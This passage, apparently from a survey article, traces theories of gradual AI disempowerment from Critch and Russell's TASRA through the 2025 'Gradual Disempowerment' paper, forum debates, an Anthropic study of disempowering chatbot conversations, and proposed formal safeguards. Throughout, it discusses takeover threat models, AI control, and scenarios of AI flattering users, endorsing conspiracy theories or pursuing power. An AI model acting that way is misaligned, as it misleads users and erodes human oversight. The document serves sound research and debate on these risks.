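In June 2023, Critch reused his own forum story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper he wrote with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. They tried to classify every way AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable. They first ask whether one company, army or other unified group is mainly responsible for the technology. If so, they ask whether that group expected the technology to have a large effect, foresaw the danger or meant to do harm, and whether it acts for a state. The answers separate, for instance, a laboratory leak from a product that harms people for profit, and a terrorist's weapon from an army's.

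Critch and Russell call the problem diffusion of responsibility when no group is responsible. Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many firms reacted to each other and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed that damage, but they might not be able to reverse damage caused by more powerful systems.

Critch and Russell then retell the story of the Production Web from Critch's 2021 post. In their analysis, the last step comes when the automated companies can get everything they need from one another and no longer have a commercial reason to protect people. As a remedy, they propose regulating algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs. For example, companies might have to account for their use of computing power, as they already do for controlled substances.

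*TASRA* cites another researcher's Alignment Forum post, but not Critch's post or Christiano's. The shared author and story show where this part of the paper came from, but the citations do not.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the literature on AI ethics. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasted two hypotheses about how AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

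Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems threatened humanity's survival on its own, but together they left society unable to cope with the blackout.

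Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection makes a global collapse more credible, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic.

The distinction has a practical use whether or not the scenario is likely. Researchers usually treat surveillance and misinformation as ethical problems, separate from the risk of extinction. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, they are part of that risk, and someone should track how they combine. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

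*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* later appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. It refers readers to a LessWrong page about the paperclip story, but does not cite Christiano's or Critch's posts. In Part II of Christiano's story, a shock also brings down a fragile, automated world, but there is no sign that Kasirzadeh took the idea from him.

### The argument in six claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) described a loss of control that does not require a collapse. Kulveit and Douglas wrote the paper with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had led a team at Anthropic. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2025, and it appeared on LessWrong within days.

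Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They do it explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
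4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on each other, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

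In this theory, "aligned" describes institutions, whereas most of the posts behind the other framings used the word for AI systems. An economy is aligned in this sense if it tends to produce what people want, even though it has no intentions.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Implicit alignment is easier to overlook than voting or shopping. For example, a factory owner who cares nothing for the workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and loses money if they are too ill to work or so angry that they strike. The owner also benefits from living in a country that teaches people to read. Nobody had to design these incentives, which exist because the factory cannot run without people.

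People's explicit influence, through votes and purchases, often depends on their labour too. Most people can spend money only because someone pays for their work, and a government that ignores an election risks a general strike. If machines replaced human labour, votes and purchases could therefore lose influence even if no law changed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people underestimate implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. That is plausible, but for the same reason there is little direct evidence of what would happen if it disappeared. No country has run its economy, army and civil service without people, so the argument relies on partial cases and reasoning about incentives.

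### What happens to the economy

Workers receive about 60% of the income an economy generates, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the gross domestic product of the United States. These figures overlap because people spend most of their wages. Companies pay people to work and then compete to sell them things, so production mostly follows what people want.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers could move to others, often ones that needed more thought. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people at almost every kind of thinking, leaving displaced workers far fewer jobs to move to. As wages fell, consumers would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what consumers want. Workers replaced by AI would also lose the chance to refuse an order or warn the public about what their company was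 doing.

A company that replaces its workers keeps all the money it saves on wages, while the lost sales are spread across every company those workers bought from. It may also be able to sell to other automated companies. So businesses could keep automating even if their owners would all prefer a world with more customers.

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures that would speed this up. One is competition. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, a company that insists on human approval for each one will lose business to companies that don't. Another is scale. A new surgeon or engineer takes years to train, but a company can make as many copies of a trained AI as it has computers to run.

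The law adds to the imbalance. Employers must follow rules on wages, safety and working hours, and pay employment taxes, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this a governance gap and expect it to widen if AI develops faster than regulators can respond.

The last pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A student who expects AI to do a job in ten years may not spend six years training for it, and a company may not build a training programme it expects to close. Fewer skilled people will then be available when employers choose between a person and a machine, which makes the machine look better.

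Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. If the economy produces Y and people decide how to use a share h of it, they control resources worth hY. When Y is 100 and h is 80%, people control 80. If AI raises output to 1,000 while their share falls to 20%, they control 200. This is relative disempowerment, because people are two and a half times as rich as before but no longer decide how most of the output is used. Standard economic statistics would make it look like a success, and most people might agree.

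If the share then fell to 5%, people would control only 50, less than they started with, which would be absolute disempowerment. This could also happen without a fall in hY if automated companies bid up the price of land and energy, which people need to grow food and heat their homes. In the worst case, many people could not afford to live.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is more speculative. It requires that people who are growing richer fail to secure their position while they still have the means. Kulveit and colleagues explain that failure by looking beyond the economy to culture and the state.

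### Culture and the state

Culture, in the paper's broad sense, includes beliefs, art, customs and the ways people treat each other. It has always needed people to create it, enjoy it and pass it on, which limits how harmful it can become. For instance, a sect that forbade its members to eat would die out, and its teachings with it.

AI can already write stories, recommend videos and act as a companion. If it comes to create and select most culture, ideas could spread because they suit the AI systems that pass them on, or because they hold people's attention, even when they harm the people who adopt them. Culture could also change much faster than before, leaving people less time to notice that a new habit or belief is bad for them.

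States depend on people in more obvious ways. They need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Rulers who faced strikes, desertion or revolt have often had to grant rights. A state that collected its revenue from AI companies and used AI to run its offices and police its streets would have much less to fear. Elections might continue, but officials would have fewer practical reasons to respect the result.

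### A government that lives on AI profits

Taxes show how this could happen in a country where every official and AI system obeys the law. In the invented figures below, revenue is assumed to be proportional to whatever the government taxes.

| | Today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's wages and spending | 80 | 15 |
| Revenue from company profits | 20 | 285 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |
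| Loss if people earn and spend 10% less | 8 (8% of the total) | 1.5 (0.5%) |
| Loss if companies make 10% less profit | 2 (2%) | 28.5 (9.5%) |

Today, a government that lets its schools and hospitals decay will eventually lose revenue, because less healthy and less educated people earn less. After automation, it would hardly notice that loss. A law that protected people at the expense of profits, such as a limit on how much farmland data centres can occupy, would cost the government nearly five times as large a share of its revenue as it would today.

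The government would have three times as much money, so it could afford to be generous. The danger is that its generosity would depend on goodwill, or on the votes of people who had lost their other ways of applying pressure. A strike by people whose work brings in 5% of the revenue would not worry a finance minister. But the companies that bring in the other 95% could ask for favours, and a minister who refused them would have less to spend than one who agreed.

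Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them as evidence. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version wanted more concrete support for the theory, but named rentier states as one place where it had some. But Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, though it had democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that the source of a government's money puts pressure on its institutions but does not alone determine what becomes of them.

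### Why one institution might not rescue another

People usually deal with a failure in one institution by using another. If companies pollute a river, voters can demand a law against it. If a government abuses its power, newspapers can expose it and businesses can withdraw their support. So people losing influence over the economy might be expected to restore it through politics, perhaps by taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds.

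Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same change would weaken every institution at once. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on lobbying and on persuading the public. If they won looser rules, they would make more money and could spend more on the next campaign. The state might welcome this because it would collect the taxes. It would also have AI tools to influence what citizens believe, which could make it harder for them to organise against the trend.

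This loop allows a gradual process to become permanent. Citizens who had lost only their wages could still vote to tax the companies. It is much harder to see how they would recover if they had also lost their influence over the government and could no longer agree on what was happening. But the argument shows only that the feedback could run in this direction, not how strong it would be, and people would still have some influence at every stage until the last.

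Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies, including tracking how much influence people still have, requiring human involvement in important decisions, taxing the income that AI generates, and helping people act together more effectively. They also call for research on how to align a whole civilisation rather than a single AI system. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

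### What the theory shares with Christiano's story

Christiano's story and the 2025 paper describe a similar experience of losing control. In both, competition stops any one company or country from slowing down, people get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong.

The cause in Part I of Christiano's story is a failure of intent alignment, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI systems can do exactly what they are told. For example, an AI adviser might truthfully tell a company's owner that replacing the last 200 employees would increase profits. The owner understands the advice, agrees with it and would make the same decision again. If most owners do this, people lose their place in the economy even though no AI system has deceived or disobeyed anyone.

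Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Critch had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, so on this point the paper is closer to his view than to Christiano's. Critch and Russell's analysis ends with automated companies that have no commercial reason to protect people, which is a version of the claim about implicit alignment, limited to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues made this claim central to their theory, extended it to culture and the state, and explained how the economy, culture and the state could undermine each other.

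The paper cites Christiano's post twice, once in its discussion of the economy, for a narrow point about overseeing AI's work, and once in a survey of related work. These citations show that Kulveit and colleagues knew the post and considered it relevant, but not that they built their theory on it.

Kulveit recalled in the LessWrong comments that he and Christiano had talked many years earlier about what happens when an AI tries to serve someone whose values conflict with each other. Kulveit thought working out the consequences of such values could lead almost anywhere, including to very bad results, and had the impression that Christiano disagreed. If that conversation influenced the paper, it probably did so by giving Kulveit a position to argue against.

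The paper is less clear about the role of violence than Christiano was after Carl Shulman pressed him about robot armies. One of the paper's authors acknowledged in the comments that it says little about how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover. This author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because a population with less influence would be easier to overthrow, roughly as a race between developers makes a takeover more likely. So the theory doesn't require a takeover, but the process could still end in one.

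### From the preprint to the conference

In July 2025 the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It was published as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view and does not have to report experiments. Its new title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, states the paper's conclusion rather than just its subject, as the old title had.

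The abstract changed slightly between the January and conference versions. The January version said that needing people keeps institutions aligned with human "interests", which the conference version changed to "preferences". A person's preferences can conflict with their interests, as when someone prefers a flattering chatbot's company to that of friends. The January version also said that AI may pursue unwanted outcomes to the extent that institutions already reward them, while the conference version says more directly that AI may amplify existing misalignments. The main argument, the three institutions and the warning that the loss could be irreversible are the same in both.

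The lay summary for *Position* on the conference's website largely repeats the summary from the forum post, including the statement that nobody has a plausible plan and the warning that disempowerment could end in human extinction. Peer review therefore seems to have changed the presentation more than the substance. Acceptance means that reviewers found the argument worth debating at a scientific conference, but it does not make the forecast more certain.

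Some forum writers saw having a formal paper as progress in itself. Zvi Mowshowitz had commented on Christiano's post in 2019 and had tried to make much the same case in his own posts. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he welcomed the new paper and called gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if AI becomes superintelligent, developers solve alignment, and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

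Academics began to use the term within weeks. In March 2025, Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp explicitly adopted the thesis in *When Autonomy Breaks* and applied it to skills. He argues that AI will outcompete people in one area after another until it no longer makes sense to rely on them for decisions or social care. People may then gradually lose the ability to do these things themselves. This goes further than anticipatory disinvestment, in which people decide not to acquire a skill, because they lose skills they already have. In July, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* discussed both gradual disempowerment and Critch and Russell's taxonomy in its review of earlier work.

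Other writers have since connected the papers to each other and to the 2019 post. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the EA Forum, treats the 2025 paper as further support for Christiano's prediction, although the paper and the prediction make different assumptions about whether the AI is aligned. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues as examples of gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends when a blackout brings down a weakened civilisation, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, factories, governments and media could all keep running after people had lost any say in what they do.

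## 2025–2026: Objections to gradual disempowerment and attempts to measure it

LessWrong readers of the 2025 paper soon asked why people would let themselves lose influence while they owned AI systems that did whatever they were told, when they could ask those systems for help.

### Would obedient AI warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to develop AI control, did not expect an existential catastrophe if developers could cheaply align each AI with the person it serves. He argued that people would start out owning the capital and holding public office. They could ask their AIs where a policy would lead and choose a different one if it would lead to a total loss of human control. Rivals would not have to cooperate, because every shareholder and minister would have a selfish reason to keep power.

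Greenblatt relied on what Christiano had called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, a person's own AI could do for them whatever another AI could do to gain influence, so people would roughly keep the share they started with. Christiano allowed for exceptions. If an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and people have 99%, but the AI uses everything it has to shape the distant future while people use only a tenth of what they have, the AI gets 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence over that future, which is a one-time loss for people.

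In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one of its authors called this a good objection and agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. The author thought it depended on how hard it is for rivals to coordinate. If coordination is hard, people might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

Steven Byrnes, the brain researcher who had defended part of shard theory, pointed out that good advice helps only people who want it. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would harm Venezuela, but he either didn't ask or didn't act on their advice. Similarly, religious fundamentalists might avoid an AI known for changing people's minds about religion. Developers could build AI that makes its users wiser, but the AI would then be steering people who were supposed to be in charge. Byrnes argued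 both sides and did not settle on either.

Kulveit thought Greenblatt overestimated how free leaders are. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister often serves an institution in return for power, money and status. He imagined someone asking a well-behaved AI about gradual disempowerment. The AI confirms the danger and recommends a massive reform of government, but won't explain how to achieve it, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching. It offers mental health advice instead. The overseers are part of an AI control system, so safeguards against a scheming AI might also stop a helpful one from assisting people who want to change their government.

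Another defender of the theory described two teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI. The people in A ask their AI to get as much power as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. The defender expected A to win, but with its people no longer in control. Greenblatt replied that B's AI could compete in the same way as A's, as long as people eventually decide how to use the resources. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output.

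He thought the disagreement depended on whether staying in charge would reduce people's resources once or continually. Suppose A and B start with equal resources. If B loses 10% of its resources once, it still has 47% of the combined total. If it falls behind A by 1% every year, its share drops to 27% after a century and below 1% after five centuries. Neither side estimated the continuing loss, so the exchange didn't settle the question.

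### Owners and the state

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argued that people would lose their wages but not their income, because the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and their AI could invest it for them. He added that if AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could also tax them.

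Beren Millidge had already rejected this kind of argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He accepted that people might live comfortably off an AI economy they contributed little to, but he did not expect this to happen by default in a competitive economy, even if people owned everything at the start.

Kulveit took one reason from Millidge's post, that investors struggle to own a representative slice of an economy while technology is transforming it. Another defender added that most people in the United States and Canada could not then legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A critic answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, which is a different problem from humanity as a whole losing its wealth.

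Kulveit's stronger point is that ownership is worth something only while a government enforces it. Davidson objected that this is already true. The reply was that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. People without wages would therefore depend more on governments that, according to the theory, would need them less.

Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership would continue to bring real control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them. A critic replied that Parliament's supporters had beheaded Charles I, others had overthrown James II, and later kings had given up powers partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. In the critic's view, this history is closer to a violent AI takeover followed by some prudent surrenders than to gradual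 disempowerment.

### Misaligned AI, or power for a few people

Davidson's main objection was that the convincing versions of the theory either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He counted only dozens of people in control of the leading states and AI companies. Like Greenblatt, he expected truthful AI to warn them, and he thought a group that small should be able to cooperate. He guessed that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. He also thought a gradual problem would leave time to study it and respond.

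Whether gradual disempowerment could happen with aligned AI depends on what "aligned" means, and the 2021 argument between Critch and Christiano also depended on the word's meaning. Kulveit used it for an AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thought gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI, even if power didn't become concentrated in a few people. He agreed that the problem disappears if "aligned" instead means acting on what humanity would want after careful reflection.

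He expected a government's AI to serve the government as an institution. If the AI used by the US government serves the state, officials will end up approving decisions they did not really make. If it serves the president personally, the country will become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. Nobody in the exchange explained in detail how that attempt would fail, and this remains the weakest part of the theory.

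Another critic considered complete disempowerment unlikely if three conditions held: developers can prevent their AI from seriously lying or tampering with measurements, AI systems do not gain strong legal rights such as property rights before people are confident that they are aligned, and there is no global war. One of the paper's authors could imagine serious disempowerment even if all three largely held, but expected the condition on legal rights to fail first.

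Davidson then tried to write the best version of the theory himself. In it, about 20 leading companies in several rival countries and regions sell AI that does not seek power but does not fully serve its users. Buyers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term dangers, and adopt beliefs that justify the choice. People who object use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so they fall behind. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but doubted that AI would stay mildly misaligned for long once millions of very capable AI systems were working on alignment.

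Matthew Barnett of Mechanize questioned whether a peaceful loss of influence would be bad. In a comment on the EA Forum's copy of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he noted that aristocrats lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because influence passed to other humans, whom aristocrats' children could join in business and the professions.

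### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit had discussed these ideas with other researchers for a year and a half and found some of their responses frustrating. On 2 February 2025, he described several ways people avoid the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*.

In the "shell game" response to gradual disempowerment, people keep moving the solution to a different institution. When told that workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state will need its citizens less, they answer that democratic culture will protect those citizens. If culture is in doubt, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but if the institutions weaken together, as "Gradual Disempowerment" argues, the last one named has to solve the whole problem by itself.

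One flinch is to change the subject suddenly, for example to whether machines will ever give good massages. Another is to mistake the theory for one the listener already knows, such as Christiano's account of influence-seeking AI. The paper had also blurred the two accounts, by crediting Christiano with arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A commenter pointed out that his 2019 post includes a sudden loss of control.

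Other researchers wanted to leave the problem to future AI. Kulveit replied that companies and governments will build that AI, and that by then weaker AI will have changed what those institutions want. He also thought that AI companies had little reason to examine the theory, because their plans concern technical risks.

Commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* offered simpler explanations. One was that people see far more big theories about AI than they can read, and most of them are bad. Kulveit thought anyone could read the paper's introduction in ten minutes, but one commenter, who knew the authors, spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still found it difficult. Another enjoyed the paper but wanted more detailed scenarios, such as what the state might look like in five years. Kulveit's warning against answering a question about one institution by pointing to another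 is fair, but people's motives for rejecting an argument are not evidence that the argument is correct.

One commenter also asked why the predicted neglect has not already happened to the many people who neither work nor pay much tax. One reason is that workers and voters care about relatives who cannot work. That protection might weaken if AI did most of the work.

### Where is the resistance?

In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička made a more academic version of the complaint about missing detail. *Why do we need social singularity?* acknowledges that the gradual scenarios include feedback loops but objects that all of them make matters worse. Jedlička asks why the scenarios leave out loops that work the other way, such as protest, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed around.

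He mainly argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of losing work to AI could similarly produce strikes, new parties or bans long before AI can replace most workers. He calls a sudden social change like this a social singularity. It could stop gradual disempowerment in some countries and speed it up in others.

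The 2025 paper partly anticipates this objection by explaining why strikes and revolts lose their force once machines do the work. But that explanation applies only late in the process. People who resist early still have the bargaining power that, according to the theory, they will later lose. Jedlička does not show that early resistance would succeed, and he uses his historical comparisons only to illustrate what could happen.

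### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

The first large measurement came in January 2026 from two Anthropic researchers working with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both helped to write the 2025 paper. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

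| Distortion | What could happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Of reality | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms an elaborate story of persecution |
| Of value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The AI declares someone the user knows "toxic" |
| Of actions | The user hands over personal decisions | The AI writes every message in a romance, and the user appears to send them unchanged |

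The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health. The user seemed severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations, but Sharma and colleagues counted vulnerability as a condition that makes harm more likely, not as harm itself.

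Most of these ratings describe what a conversation could lead to, since researchers who see only a transcript rarely learn what the user did next. They did learn that some users had acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, and that others had sent messages it had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers looked for a trend in conversations on which people had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers do not claim that the models caused the rise. The mix of people sending feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

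Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and many developers train models partly on human approval. A network that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. These findings modestly support the step in Davidson's scenario where buyers choose AI that serves them badly. But the researchers note that some people may simply want to defer.

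The study counts people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, however few options they have, so none of this measures humanity's influence over its institutions. It would count an unemployed citizen who understands that the government ignores them as empowered, but not a president with absurd beliefs, despite the president's enormous influence.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If people in those teams let the AI form their judgments, important work could stop reflecting human values even if humans still nominally did it. The study did not test whether this is happening in workplaces.

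### The falling share of pay

Economic statistics are more directly relevant to the theory, though they are easy to misread. In the United States, employee pay and benefits make up a smaller share of national income than they did around 1970.

If the theory is right, this share should fall at an early stage. But the comparison covers decades in which AI replaced few workers, so much of the fall probably has other causes. Employee pay is also not directly comparable with the 60% labour share in the 2025 paper, because measures of labour income differ in what they include. Most importantly, income that does not go to employees still goes largely to people, including shareholders and the self-employed. The fall may therefore reflect influence moving from workers to owners, as Davidson expects, without humanity as a whole losing any.

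### Models and proposed safeguards

Researchers who want to prevent gradual disempowerment have few established methods. Duvenaud has called the subject "much less shovel-ready" than the risk of an AI that behaves well until it can seize power.

Sahoo (2026) attempts a formal model in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In the model, governments attend to visible crises and neglect slower dangers, and AI systems that select news to attract attention make this worse. Each crisis takes money and experts away from long-term planning, so officials become less able to question AI recommendations, and they delegate more to AI. Meanwhile, the AI continues to apply values that people chose years earlier and may since have outgrown.

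In Sahoo's simulations, a set of assumed feedback loops pushes human capacity to govern past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as giving people a way to contest AI decisions, only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. The dates depend on the assumptions, so they are not forecasts for any actual government. Sahoo proposes stronger measures, including protected budgets for prevention, decisions that people must deliberate on without relying on AI, and limits on using economic power to buy political influence.

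Heitzig and Potham try to build the protection into the AI itself. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the AI does not try to learn what people want. It tries to keep them able to achieve whatever they might want. For each possible goal g, let C be the probability that a person achieves it, reduced somewhat if success would take a long time. The person's power is

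I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum covers all their possible goals. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt worked only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the person would have 0 bits.

The AI then combines everyone's power using

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where this sum covers all people and ξ determines how strongly the formula favours those with little power. With ξ = 1 and two people, it gives:

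| First person | Second person | Combined power P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 |
| 20 bits | 0 bits | just below 0 |

Under this objective, no amount of extra power for one person can make up for another having none. An AI with this objective would therefore also have reason to oppose the concentration of power that Davidson considers more likely than universal disempowerment.

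Heitzig and Potham prove that a short list of requirements leads to the logarithm and the power of C in the first formula. One requirement is that two reliable options should count for more than two gambles. The requirements don't determine the exact exponent of 2 or the way C treats delay, which Heitzig and Potham chose partly because they were simple and natural. They also assume that the AI has a good model of the world and of how people behave, and they leave practical tests to a companion paper.

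Even if the objective works, somebody has to adopt it. A company whose AI protects everyone's options may lose business to one whose AI maximises profit, which is the kind of pressure the 2025 paper describes. The proof covers only what one AI should aim for, not how to get rival companies to choose that aim.

### What would count as evidence?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides gradual disempowerment into four steps that each need their own evidence: AI takes over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, realistic ways to restore it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers has reached only the first step if its managers can still overrule or replace the system.

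The best evidence for the theory would be a case where AI followed its instructions, an institution came to need people less, and the institution then served them worse despite serious attempts to change it. For example, a regional government might come to rely on taxes from data centres instead of taxes on wages, then let its schools decline despite repeated objections from voters. To rule out Davidson's explanation, researchers would also have to show that the region's leaders and the data centres' owners wanted to change course but could not.

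If such regions kept their schools and restricted the data centres, that would count against the theory, particularly if they did so as easily as places that still relied on wages. It would also count against the theory if companies brought back human approval for important decisions without losing business. Rising living standards would not, because under the theory people get richer at first.

Researchers would also need to know how much influence people had before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. A government that ignores its voters in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence for gradual disempowerment unless it listened to them more before it adopted AI.
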